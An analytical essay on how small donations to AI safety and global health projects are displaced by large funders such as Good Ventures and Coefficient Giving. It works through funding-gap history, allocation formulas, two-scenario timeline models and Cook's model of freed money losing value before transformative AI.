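This assumes that needs expire at random, but a charity that knows when each need will expire can spend its money on the oldest first. In Shulman's example, a charity's gap grows by $100 million a year, each need lasts about a year, and the foundation pays half the gap each year. In the first year it pays $50 million and leaves $50 million. In the second year the gap is $150 million, so it pays $75 million, which is enough to cover the needs left from the first year. After some years the foundation is paying $100 million a year and almost nothing expires, although it has never paid more than half the gap. A small donor's gift then mostly saves the foundation money.

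An organization's growth works in the small donor's favor. A reader of Shulman's post noted that a young organization with enough money in its first year will probably need more in its second, so its funding gap in the second year might be as large as it would have been without the donor's gift, or larger. Shulman agreed, and counted this among the things that determine how fast gaps decay.

A foundation could avoid the problem by paying half of each year's new gap and leaving any older gap to others. An earlier gift would then no longer reduce its grant. But the older needs might stay unmet, and a foundation that cares about them may not want to take that risk.

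Any choice of x for an AI safety project is a guess. The chance to fund tools for monitoring AI systems in 2027 and 2028 will end fairly soon, and the arrival of transformative AI could permanently end the chance to fund other projects. A scholarship fund, by contrast, can usually take the money a year later and support next year's students.

### The argument over the 50 percent share

Hoffman thought Good Ventures should have paid much more than half. He argued that a fair share based on how much larger Good Ventures was than GiveWell's other donors would probably be over 80 percent. He also disliked the idea of bargaining with small donors at all. They hadn't started to withdraw their gifts, so he saw no reason for Good Ventures to act as if they would.

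Karnofsky replied that he hadn't seen individual donors as opponents and had tried to work out what he and they would have agreed if they could have talked. He expected individual giving to grow, and to grow more slowly if Good Ventures paid for everything. If the split followed what individuals were giving at the time, they could get Good Ventures to pay more by giving less. He thought 50 percent was within the range of what might be fair in the long run.

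The 50 percent and 80 percent figures for Good Ventures' share of the funding gap partly measure different things. Half seems about right based on 2014 giving, when Good Ventures gave slightly more than all of GiveWell's individual donors together. Hoffman's 80 percent is easier to defend based on the roughly $10 billion Good Ventures planned to give away eventually. A higher share also makes a small donor's gift matter less over time. If none of the gap expires and a foundation pays 80 percent of it each year, the charity is better off by only a fifth of the donor's gift after one year, compared with half under a 50 percent split.

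Their deeper disagreement was over what small donors would do with their money if Good Ventures paid in full. Karnofsky thought Good Ventures' money would do slightly more good at the top charities than if saved, but that individuals would move theirs to something considerably worse. He guessed that the second effect was larger. Others were less sure. One contributor to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, suggested that small donors might start looking for promising new projects that the foundation had missed. GiveWell could also have recommended new charities once the old ones had enough, and many donors might have followed. Nobody had tested how donors would respond. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had made the 2015 decision quickly, and he had preferred splitting partly because full funding would be hard to reverse.

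Hoffman also accused GiveWell of misleading its donors into thinking that the charities were short of money, when a foundation with billions had chosen not to pay. He called this "funding gap theater" and proposed that Good Ventures either fund the charities fully or stop, and that GiveWell offer refunds to donors who felt misled. Karnofsky answered that the shortage was real, because Good Ventures had said publicly that it wouldn't pay more than its share, and charities would deliver fewer bednets if individuals didn't give.

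He was right about any single year, but over several years it depends on how much of the gap carries over from one year to the next. If a tenth of the gap expired each year, a donor whose $100 bought bednets in 2015 would have caused Good Ventures to give $82 less over the following years, and she might reasonably have felt misled.

### From gaps to budgets

In 2016, Good Ventures stopped tying its grants to GiveWell's funding gaps. Instead, it set a budget for the top charities based on its total giving and other priorities. That year the budget was $50 million, about as much as the year before.

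The reason was that Good Ventures had changed its mind about what it could do with money it saved. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) tried to estimate the value of the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give away. He imagined four ways that dollar might do five times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities. One was that reducing the risks from advanced AI or pandemics would come to need billions. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. A 34 percent chance of doing five times as much good has a higher expected value than the certainty of doing as much good as today.

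By that reasoning, Good Ventures should have given the top charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky had little confidence in the estimate and didn't want to cut charities off every time his views changed. He also wanted to keep supporting some conventional charity in case his more unusual ideas were wrong. Splitting remained his default for hard cases of coordinating with other donors, but it was not a reason for the $50 million.

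Under a fixed budget, a small donor who gives to one of the top charities doesn't reduce Good Ventures' total. But whoever divides up the $50 million can still move the amount of her gift from her charity to another on the list. d would then be 1 for the charity and 0 for the group, at least until Good Ventures sets the next budget.

Some large funders still use fixed shares. According to GiveWell (2017), Coefficient and Good Ventures limit their support for GiveWell's operations to 20 percent of the operating costs. When they are at that limit, the rule works a little like a match. If other donors pay for another $1 of costs, Coefficient can add up to 25 cents and still be paying a fifth of the total.

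### Equal bars

Coefficient now tries to give GiveWell enough money that the two have roughly the same funding bar. If GiveWell's last grant does more good per dollar than Coefficient's last health grant, Coefficient can do more good with the same budget by moving money to GiveWell.

This practice is easiest to trace in global health, where both organizations publish their funding bars. Coefficient has the same leaders and main source of money in AI safety, so the global health case is a fair guide to how it thinks about other donors' money, but not to the size of d for an AI safety project.

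Suppose Coefficient holds GiveWell and its own health program to the same bar, so the next dollar is worth the same in each. Suppose also that an extra $10 million reduces that value by 1 percent at GiveWell and by 4 percent in Coefficient's program. If a donor gives $10,000 to a charity in the program, the next dollar there becomes worth slightly less than the next dollar at GiveWell. Coefficient then moves $8,000 from its program to GiveWell to make the two equal again. The program ends up with $2,000 more than before and GiveWell with $8,000 more.

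If the donor gives the $10,000 to GiveWell instead, Coefficient moves $2,000 from GiveWell to its own program, and the result is the same. If the value of the next dollar falls at rate a in the area she gives to and at rate b in the other, Coefficient withdraws an amount equal to a/(a + b) of her gift from the area she chose. That fraction is 4/5 if she gives to Coefficient's own program and 1/5 if she gives to GiveWell. Most of the money ends up in the area where returns fall more slowly, whichever area she chose.

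Coefficient thinks that returns fall more slowly at GiveWell than in Coefficient's own health program. It says this is partly because GiveWell has many other funders and partly because GiveWell supports work such as delivering vaccines and bednets, which can expand more easily than research or advocacy.

Coefficient Giving has also said that other donors' gifts affect what it gives. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that GiveWell had expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024 but raised $307 million. The shortfall left GiveWell with better projects it couldn't afford, which gave Coefficient a reason to contribute. That reason would have been weaker if other donors had given the missing $114 million.

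This was the less important of two reasons. The other was a new method of comparing the two organizations' estimates, which made GiveWell's grants look 44 percent better. A $10,000 gift is too small for anyone at Coefficient to notice in a comparison that moves by that much between reviews. Coefficient would see the gift only as a tiny part of GiveWell's annual total. The gift might change a decision about millions of dollars, but far more often it would have no effect.

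### The $1 billion commitment to GiveWell

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason was that Coefficient expected Good Ventures and other funders to have much more to give in the coming years. Coefficient wanted to fund good projects now, while fewer funders were competing for them, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. A secondary reason was AI progress, because transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that global health needs fewer donations.

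Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for health grants from about 2,000, the figure in 80,000 Hours' guide, to about 1,000, which by its own conversion is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had lowered its bar earlier in the year from 8 times the benchmark to 6, so its marginal grants still looked better than Coefficient's. Coefficient said it would consider raising its own bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell's bar stayed at 6 times the benchmark.

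Coefficient described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. It was relying on future gifts that depend on the price of some very volatile assets, how much of that wealth goes to charity soon, and how much of the charity goes to global health. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warned that the future money might come to little or nothing. Coefficient soon extended the surge, promising the further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 that Reid reported.

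When GiveWell has more money, it lowers its bar for funding. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets the bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund every project it finds above it. GiveWell estimated that lowering the bar from 8 to 6 would allow about $90 million in grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made. A small donor who gives to GiveWell should therefore judge her gift by the projects near the bar, which do less good per dollar than most of what GiveWell funds.

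Coefficient Giving told other donors that an additional dollar to GiveWell would do less good than in the past couple of years, and that it was partly rational for some of them to give elsewhere. It also thought they could easily overreact. Donors choosing between GiveWell and Coefficient's own health program had no new reason to prefer either one, since Coefficient was still trying to make an additional dollar do equal good in both.

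GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to make about $1 billion in 2026, nearly all of which Coefficient's money could cover. A manager of another global health fund therefore suggested on the EA Forum that GiveWell's other donors support smaller charities for a year and come back if GiveWell needed them.

A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, objected that this treated GiveWell's capacity as fixed. Earlier in the year, many people had assumed that GiveWell couldn't grant more than $500 million or $600 million, but its plans roughly doubled once it expected more money. The fund manager replied that the argument only required GiveWell to have some limit that the money already promised might reach, and noted that GiveWell had received more than it granted in 2021, 2022 and 2023. By GiveWell's count, the two amounts were close in 2024, when it raised $415 million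 and directed $397 million to charities.

GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years, which is good evidence that its capacity isn't fixed. But new researchers need time to find and check projects, so GiveWell could leave some of the money it receives in 2026 unspent until 2027 or later. A small donor's gift would then pay for a later grant, and perhaps a worse one if GiveWell has lowered its funding bar again by then.

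Capacity in AI safety has also been hard to predict. Coefficient's giving there is on track to nearly triple in 2026, a rise that Berger hadn't counted on in March. It is therefore risky for the donor to assume that the monitoring team's funding gap will stay at $500,000, as the argument for a d of 1 requires.

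## What a gift adds to short-timeline and long-timeline work

Even with a good guess for d, the donor knows only part of what her gift adds to short-timeline work, because the rest depends on what Coefficient does with the money it withdraws from the monitoring team.

Coefficient could spend that money on other short-timeline projects, on long-timeline projects or on other causes, or it could save it. The release mix, r, is the share that goes to each. Together, d and r give the effective allocation, which is the change in total spending on each kind of work once all funders have responded:

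effective allocation = (1 − d) × chosen project + d × release mix

As an illustration, suppose she gives the team $10,000 and d is 0.8. Coefficient withdraws $8,000, so the team gains $2,000. Coefficient puts 25 percent of the $8,000 into other short-timeline projects, 35 percent into long-timeline work and 20 percent into other causes, and saves the remaining 20 percent. Short-timeline work therefore gains $4,000 in all, $2,000 for the team and $2,000 for the other projects. The table compares this with a gift to a scholarship fund that has the same d.

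| What gains | Gift to the monitoring team | Gift to the scholarship fund |
|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline work | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Long-timeline work | $2,800 | $4,800 |
| Other causes | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Coefficient's savings | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Her choice between the two affects where only $2,000 goes, because the other $8,000 goes to the same four places either way. Her nominal allocation, the split of the cheques she writes, can be 100 percent short-timeline while her effective allocation is 40 percent.

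Coefficient might spend the freed money on a different mix of work depending on which project gets the gift. If the grantmakers who fund monitoring tools have their own budget, they may spend the whole $8,000 on other short-timeline projects. If the scholarship program has its own budget too, the donor's choice moves the full $10,000 from one kind of work to the other, even though d is still 0.8. Coefficient hasn't published a budget for its short-timelines team, and its other AI teams fund both kinds of work. Money freed from the monitoring grant could therefore go to long-timeline work within the same program.

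### Splits that are out of reach

A donor who wants 60 percent of her money to end up in short-timeline work can't always get it by writing the right cheques. The most she can do is give everything to the monitoring team. With the release mix above, the short-timeline share is then

(1 − d) + 0.25d = 1 − 0.75d

That reaches 60 percent only if d is at most 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53.

| d for both projects | Lowest short-timeline share she can get | Highest |
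|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |

The lower limit matters to a donor who thinks short-timeline work is a waste of money. If d is 0.8, she pays for $2,000 of short-timeline work even if she gives only to scholarships.

At any d above zero, some of the displaced money goes to other causes and savings, so the two kinds of work can't each gain half of the gift. The donor can still make their gains equal. With a d of 0.8, she would give $7,000 to the team and $3,000 to the scholarship fund, and each kind of work would gain $3,400.

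Displacement rates usually differ between projects. Suppose d is 0.8 for the monitoring team, which Coefficient follows closely, and 0.2 for the scholarship fund, which it pays little attention to. A $10,000 gift to the fund then adds $8,700 to long-timeline work and $500 to short-timeline work. If she gives $5,000 to each project, short-timeline work gains $2,250 and long-timeline work gains $5,750. For both kinds of work to gain the same amount, she would have to give the team about 87 percent of her money.

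How much she can add to short-timeline work depends only on the short-timeline project's d. If she wants 60 percent and the team's d is 0.8, changing what she gives the scholarship fund won't get her there. She needs to find another short-timeline project from which Coefficient would withdraw less.

### A funder that plans for two scenarios

A simple model shows where a release mix could come from. A large funder has a budget B and thinks transformative AI will arrive early with probability p and late with probability 1 − p. S is what everyone together spends on short-timeline work, and L is what everyone spends on long-timeline work. The funder chooses its grants to make this sum as large as possible:

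p·log(S) + (1 − p)·log(L)

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so the next dollar does half as much good when spending is twice as high.

The next dollar is worth p/S in short-timeline work and (1 − p)/L in long-timeline work. The funder moves money toward the work where the next dollar is worth more and stops when the two values are equal. They are equal when S = pT and L = (1 − p)T, where T is the total that everyone gives, including the funder.

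When a small donor gives g to either kind of work, T rises by g, and the funder adjusts its grants until S has risen by p·g and L by (1 − p)·g. The split of her money between the timelines therefore depends on the funder's forecast, whichever kind of work she chose.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a funder has $100 million and a p of 0.4. Without her gift, it spends $40 million on short-timeline work and $60 million on long-timeline work. If she gives $10,000 to the monitoring team, the total rises to $100,010,000, and the funder wants 40 percent of that, or $40,004,000, to go to short-timeline work. She has already given $10,000 of it, so the funder pays the other $39,994,000 and spends its remaining $60,006,000 on long-timeline work. Her gift therefore adds $4,000 to short-timeline work and $6,000 to long-timeline work. A gift to scholarships would have the same effect.

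In the effective allocation formula, this case has d = 1 and a release mix of 40 percent short and 60 percent long. The funder withdraws the whole $10,000 from the monitoring team but spends $4,000 of it on other short-timeline projects, so its short-timeline spending falls by only $6,000.

Economists who study foreign aid use nearly the same model. In *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999) consider a government that gives a weight of α to one kind of spending, say education, and 1 − α to everything else. If a donor gives aid for schools and the government can treat it as ordinary revenue, the government spends a share α of it on education, as it does with taxes.

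The idea is much older than the model. In 1947 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, an economist at the World Bank, joked that when the Bank believed it was paying for a power station, it was really paying for a brothel. In the 1950s the Bank lent only for infrastructure, and some member countries asked it to lend for health and education too. Its president answered that they could pay for those with the money its infrastructure loans had freed up.

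Aid donors can punish a government that diverts their money, for example by giving less the next year. In the model of Devarajan and colleagues, the government loses θ for every dollar by which education spending falls short of what the donor wanted. An extra dollar of aid then raises education spending by α/(1 − θ). With α at 0.4 and θ at 0.2, that is 50 cents, compared with 40 cents without a penalty. A large enough penalty makes the government spend all the aid as the donor wanted. A donor with $10,000 cannot punish Coefficient this way, so her θ is zero.

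The exact split depends on the assumption that the good done grows with the logarithm of spending. If it grows with the square root instead, returns fall more slowly, and a funder with a p of 0.4 puts only 31 percent of the money into short-timeline work. Jaag (2026) proves a more general result in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* for a public authority that pays for several services, each with its own private donors. An extra gift to any one service raises spending on all of them, and the largest share goes where the value of the next dollar falls most slowly. Coefficient's comparison of its own health program with GiveWell works the same way.

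The funder's weights may also reflect how useful it thinks each kind of work would be. Say it sees a 40 percent chance of early arrival, but thinks short-timeline work would be twice as useful in that case as long-timeline work would be if arrival were late. It then puts 57 percent of the money into short-timeline work. So a donor can't infer Coefficient's forecast from its spending, even if she can sort every grant by timeline.

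Coefficient's forecast affects what it funds. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into critical gaps they hadn't received good applications for. This work takes more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking, and they closed a request for proposals to make room for it. Freed money therefore probably goes to urgent work more often than it did a few years ago, though no published figure shows by how much.

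### When the funder can't restore its preferred split

The model fails if small donors give more to one kind of work than the funder wants spent on it in total, because the funder can cut its own grants to zero but can't take back anyone else's money. In the $100 million example, this happens once small donors have given about $66.7 million to short-timeline work. All funders together then have $166.7 million, and small donors have already given the full 40 percent that the funder wants spent on short-timeline work. Every further dollar they give to short-timeline work raises its total funding by a dollar, because the funder has no grants left there to cut.

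A donor with $10,000 won't reach the total Coefficient would want spent on a category as broad as short-timeline work, but she could for a narrow one, such as an obscure type of monitoring where that total is only a few thousand dollars.

Other large funders can push a dominant funder to the same limit. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that new AI fortunes should fund more large grantmakers instead of a larger Coefficient, because grantees depend too heavily on one organization and nobody can make up for its mistakes. The two-scenario model gives small donors another reason to agree with him.

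Suppose one funder has $150 million and a p of 0.4, and another has $50 million and a p of 0.7. Both consider everyone's spending when they allocate their own. The smaller funder thinks short-timeline work gets too little and gives it all $50 million. The larger one wants $80 million of the combined $200 million to go there, so it adds $30 million and puts its other $120 million into long-timeline work. The smaller funder's forecast doesn't change the overall split, and a small donor's wouldn't either.

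If each funder has $100 million, the one with short timelines puts all of it into short-timeline work. The other wants only $80 million there but can't remove the extra $20 million, so it puts all of its own money into long-timeline work. If a small donor then gives $10,000 to either kind of work, neither funder has a reason to move money between the two, so the kind she chose gains the full $10,000.

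Coefficient supplies roughly two-thirds of the field's money, so it is closer to the $150 million funder. If it wanted 40 percent of all spending to go to short-timeline work, it could restore that split even if every other donor gave only to short-timeline projects.

A donor might instead ask Coefficient to promise not to cut a project's grant because of her gift. Jaag studies promises of this kind, in which a public authority agrees to withdraw no more than a given share of each gift. Such a promise caps d, and a promise to withdraw nothing makes d zero.

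A funder's promise not to cut its grants in response to gifts can hurt the cause it protects. Suppose one donor gives $10,000 to monitoring tools, which are short-timeline work, and others give $90,000 to scholarships, which are long-timeline work. Without a promise, a funder with a p of 0.4 would adjust its grants until short-timeline work had gained $40,000 and long-timeline work $60,000. If it promised to cut nothing, the gains would be $10,000 and $90,000. The promise would protect the first donor's gift, but short-timeline work would lose the $30,000 that the funder would otherwise have moved there in response to the scholarship gifts. Jaag shows that an authority can't avoid this problem by varying its promises. If a service gets more from the pooled gifts than its own donors gave, any set of promises that changes the authority's spending leaves that service with less.

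### What the gift is worth

A donor who cares about results more than budgets can put values into the same formula:

value per dollar = (1 − d) × value of the project + d × average value of the release mix

Suppose she values a dollar for the monitoring team at 3 and a dollar of Coefficient's marginal spending at 1. If the team's d is 0.8, her gift to it is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 per dollar. A long-timeline project she values at 1.5 per dollar is the better choice if Coefficient would withdraw nothing from it. The monitoring team is better only if its d is below 0.75.

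Her figure of 1 for the release mix is a weighted average across uses of the money that she may value very differently. With the mix used earlier, for example, the average would be exactly 1 if she rated the next dollar at 2 in other short-timeline projects, 0.8 in long-timeline work, 0.3 in other causes and 0.8 in Coefficient's savings. The figure for savings is the hardest to guess because it depends on when Coefficient spends the money and on what.

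Splitting her gift between two projects gives a value between theirs. If her only goal is to do the most expected good, she should give everything to the project with the higher value. Splitting makes more sense for a donor who has a target mix in mind or doesn't want to bet everything on one timeline.

Donors can easily leave out the factor (1 − d) when a project looks excellent. Budolfson and Spears describe the good a donated dollar does as a product of several factors: how much good the charity's extra activity does, how much activity an extra dollar in its budget pays for, and how much a donated dollar adds to that budget. If one of these is zero, particularly the effect on the budget, the whole product is zero even if the charity scores very well on everything else. They call this the "hidden zero problem". With full displacement, a gift to the monitoring team adds nothing to the team's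 budget, though it may still do some good because of the release mix.

Donors may have options well above 1.5 that wouldn't lead Good Ventures to give less. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says Coefficient can typically point outside funders to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some of these, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy, are for work Good Ventures won't fund, so it has no grant to cut. The estimate comes from Coefficient's own appeal to people giving at least $250,000 a year, and it predates most of the growth in Coefficient's grants. Small donors may not hear about the same opportunities.

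According to the same appeal, some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give them about one dollar more. The project then gets two dollars, and Good Ventures has one dollar less for its marginal grants. In this case d is −1, and for a project rated at 3 the formula gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

### Todd's argument and the red-team reply

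If a dollar in the chosen project is worth the same as a dollar of the funder's marginal spending, d drops out of the value formula. Benjamin Todd argued in *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021) that the two are worth roughly the same when a small donor gives to a project that a large funder already supports.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that small gifts could still do good, in reply to people who thought them pointless because large donors were taking all the best opportunities. He used the example of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to which Coefficient had recently given $11 million. If a small donor gives the center $1,000, either its budget grows by $1,000 or Coefficient gives $1,000 less in its next round. In the first case, the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Coefficient's grant. In the second, Coefficient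 has $1,000 more for other work aimed at the long-term future. Todd expected some mixture of the two, and thought the gift would do about as much good as Coefficient's marginal grants either way.

He found this encouraging because the donor gets roughly the results of a foundation with a full-time research staff just by looking through its list of grants. Todd also cited Shulman's argument about donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where the whole pool goes. With $10,000, a donor can buy a 1 percent chance of directing $1 million. If large sums did more good per dollar than small ones, she could match that in expectation by entering the lottery.

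A critic responded on the EA Forum with a "red team" post, a deliberate attempt to find weak points in Todd's case. The critic assumed that Coefficient had already met the needs of the best organizations. The post asked why a project that Coefficient supports would need more money, and why a small donor should think a project is any good if Coefficient doesn't support it.

The critic mainly objected to Todd's account of the freed $1,000. If Coefficient gives away a fixed sum each year, it will spend the money on its next-best option, and Todd is right. But if Coefficient funds everything above a fixed bar, it has already funded every project that qualifies, and the $1,000 stays unspent. The same happens if it funds every good project its staff have time to evaluate. The critic thought this was the most likely description, because Todd estimated that the large donors in his circle were giving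 away only about 1 percent of their money each year.

This disagreement is about the second half of the value formula, which measures the good done by the freed money. For the monitoring team, with a d of 0.8, the gift is worth 1.4 per dollar if the freed money does as much good as Coefficient's marginal grants, and 0.6 if it does no good.

Todd replied that funders who mean to give away nearly everything will lower the bar when they have more money, though this can take years. In his made-up example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 and the next $100 billion does 10. Funders with $10 billion do 190 units per dollar on average. If small donors add $1 million, it does 100 units per dollar, less than the average but the same as the large funders' own last dollar. If another giant donor adds $10 billion instead, most of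 that money does only 10 units per dollar, and its average is 19.

Another reader doubted that returns fall so smoothly. A research group spends most of its money on salaries, so once it has hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, or everyone its managers can supervise, more money may achieve very little. Todd answered that an organization can nearly always find some use for 1 percent more money, and that returns fall gradually across a whole field. His answer is stronger for a field than for one small team. The monitoring team might have no good use for another $10,000 this year, but some other AI safety group very likely does.

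Events since 2021 have mostly supported Todd's view that the money would get spent. He expected Coefficient to increase its grantmaking severalfold during the decade, and its AI safety commitments are on track to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. It has also lowered its bar for global health grants as it expected more money, as he said funders would.

The critic's third description still fits part of what Coefficient does. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. An extra $10,000 doesn't give its grantmakers more time to investigate new projects, but it can enlarge an existing grant with almost no extra work. Coefficient has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, and the money a small gift frees could plausibly go to these. Such uses may do less good than a promising new project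 would, in which case the donor should give the release mix a lower value, but not zero.

### How much disagreement costs

Todd's argument is reassuring for donors who trust Coefficient's judgment about marginal grants, but a donor may think Coefficient has the timing wrong. Devarajan and colleagues note that what aid actually pays for matters only if the donor and the recipient want different things. The two-scenario model can show how much it matters.

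Let q be the donor's own probability that transformative AI arrives early. She values the next short-timeline dollar at q/S. Since the funder has set S at pT, that is q/p times as much as the funder thinks its marginal dollar is worth. By the same steps, she values the next long-timeline dollar at (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the funder displaces her gift completely, a share p goes to short-timeline work and the rest to long-timeline work, so the gift is worth

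p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

A fully displaced gift is therefore worth 1 to her whatever she believes about timelines. Her forecast affects only how much better she could have done if the money had stayed where she put it. The table again uses a funder with a p of 0.4.

| Donor's chance of early arrival (q) | Short-timeline gift that stays put | Long-timeline gift that stays put | Fully displaced gift | Share of the better gift's value lost to displacement |
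|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1 | 25% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 33% |
| 80% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1 | 50% |

A donor who agrees with the funder about how likely AI is to arrive early loses nothing and has no reason to care which timeline her gift supports. If she thinks early arrival is twice as likely as the funder does, she loses half of what a short-timeline gift could have done.

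These losses come from timing alone. They apply when the donor and the funder agree about everything else and all the freed money stays in AI safety. If the donor thinks malaria nets are worth much less than AI safety work, she loses more than the table shows on every freed dollar that goes to nets.

A donor can also use the table to check high ratings. To value a short-timeline project at 3 because of timing alone, she would need to put the chance of early arrival at 90 percent while the funder puts it at 30 percent. If their forecasts are closer than that, most of her 3 must come from a belief that the team is much better than those the funder's other marginal grants support, and she should ask what she knows about the team that the funder doesn't.

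Some donors disagree with large funders that strongly. One donor to animal charities wrote on the EA Forum that they liked roughly a third of a large animal welfare fund's grants and were unsure whether some of the others did any good. They guessed that the fund's average grant was worth a third to a half as much as a gift to a charity they chose themselves. If such a gift completely displaced the fund's own giving to that charity, it would lose between half and two-thirds of its value.

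A donor in that position has good reason to look for projects the large funder wouldn't support. In *My 2025 donations so far*, an AI safety donor describes a change of this kind. He had given about $460,000 in 2025, including $100,000 of Manifund's money. He had been giving "on behalf of the AI safety community" but decided to back whatever he was unusually excited about, partly because he controlled only a tiny share of the community's money. A donor who tries to choose projects the way the whole field would is likely to pick ones that Coefficient also wants to fund, where d is high.

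How much a donor loses to full displacement depends on Coefficient's view of timelines. If Coefficient raises p, its probability of early arrival, from 40 to 60 percent, a donor whose own probability q is 80 percent loses a quarter of the value of her short-timeline gift instead of half. A donor whose q is 20 percent loses half the value of a long-timeline gift instead of a quarter.

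## When the freed money is spent later or never

In the worked example of the monitoring team, Coefficient withdrew $8,000 and saved $1,600 of it. That money does good only once Coefficient spends it, and transformative AI may arrive first. Malaria nets that Coefficient plans to buy in 2035 will be useless if AI has killed everyone by then, and few people may need them if AI has made the whole world rich.

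### Cook's model

Tristan Cook quantified this loss in *Calculating how much small donors funge with money*. He imagines a large funder that ensures a charity has all the money it can use this year, so a small donor's dollar to that charity leaves the funder with one more dollar for later.

Each year the funder spends a fixed fraction f of the money it started with, always on work as good as the charity's. Transformative AI arrives after t years, and money is worthless from then on. By that time the funder has spent f·t of its money, or all of it if AI takes longer than 1/f years. The freed dollar therefore keeps this share of its value:

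min(f·t, 1)

If the funder spends a tenth of its original money each year (f = 0.1) and AI arrives after four years, the funder will have spent 40 percent of that money by then. The freed dollar is worth 40 cents, because the other 60 cents are still unspent.

Nobody knows t, so a donor has to average over the dates she thinks possible. Suppose she puts a 25 percent chance on AI arriving in two years, 25 percent on five years and 50 percent on 15 years. With f at 0.1, the freed dollar keeps

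0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.675

or 67.5 percent of its value. She would get too high an answer if she averaged the dates first. The average arrival date is 9.25 years away, which would give 92.5 percent. But the funder runs out of money after ten years, so the long wait in the late case can't make up for the money it leaves unspent in the early ones.

Cook applied the model to Coefficient's global health giving, using figures from around 2022. He took his timelines for artificial general intelligence from the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave a 25 percent chance of its arrival by 2029 and 50 percent by 2039. Coefficient had said it should spend 8 to 10 percent of the relevant assets each year. Cook gave it about a 20 percent chance of reaching that target and roughly estimated that it had been spending 2 to 5 percent. With these inputs, a freed dollar kept about 55 percent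 of its value. With shorter timelines, a 25 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2030, it kept about 35 percent.

At the time, the programs GiveWell recommended did 7 to 8 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash. If a fully displaced gift to one of them kept 55 percent of its value, it did only about 4 times as much good as cash. Cook suggested that small donors look for programs rated between 5 and 7 times cash, just below Coefficient's bar, because Coefficient would have no grant to withdraw from them.

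He was confident that the effect was real but thought it was probably smaller than his model implied. One reader pointed out that years might pass between the first very capable AI and the point where money stops mattering. During such a slow takeoff, a funder could hurry to spend what it had left. Cook added a term for this, where p is the probability of a slow takeoff and c is how much good the hurried spending does compared with ordinary spending:

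min(f·t, 1) + (1 − min(f·t, 1)) × p × c

If the funder has spent 40 percent of its money when AI arrives, p is 0.4, and c is 0.25, the freed dollar is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 46 cents instead of 40. Cook's own inputs raised his results by about five percentage points. He was almost certain that c is below 1 in global health, because a funder in a hurry has to accept worse projects and many health programs take years to produce benefits.

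### Faster spending and shorter timelines

Cook's inputs are now about four years old, and both f and t have changed.

The best public record of f is Good Ventures' tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. In the year to June 2024, the latest shown there, the foundation paid out $377 million, just under 5 percent of the $7.94 billion it held at the end of the year. Tuna and Moskovitz had put in $2.7 billion over two years, and the foundation's assets had nearly doubled.

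The foundation holds only part of the couple's wealth. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put that wealth at $20 billion and their 2025 giving at more than $600 million, or about 3 percent of it. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If nearly all of that came from the same $20 billion, the couple would be giving away close to 10 percent of their wealth that year.

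The fortune has probably grown, though. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that his stake would be worth billions. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved the stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. If their charitable money is now $30 billion, then $2 billion a year is less than 7 percent of it.

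This table shows what share of its value a freed dollar keeps at several spending rates. The last column averages these shares over the three arrival dates, using the same probabilities as before.

| Spent each year (f) | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 15% | 45% | 28% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 46% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 68% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

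Foundations usually state their spending as a share of what they have left, which makes the loss slightly bigger. A funder that pays out 10 percent of its remaining money each year still has 66 percent of the original sum after four years, compared with 60 percent in Cook's model.

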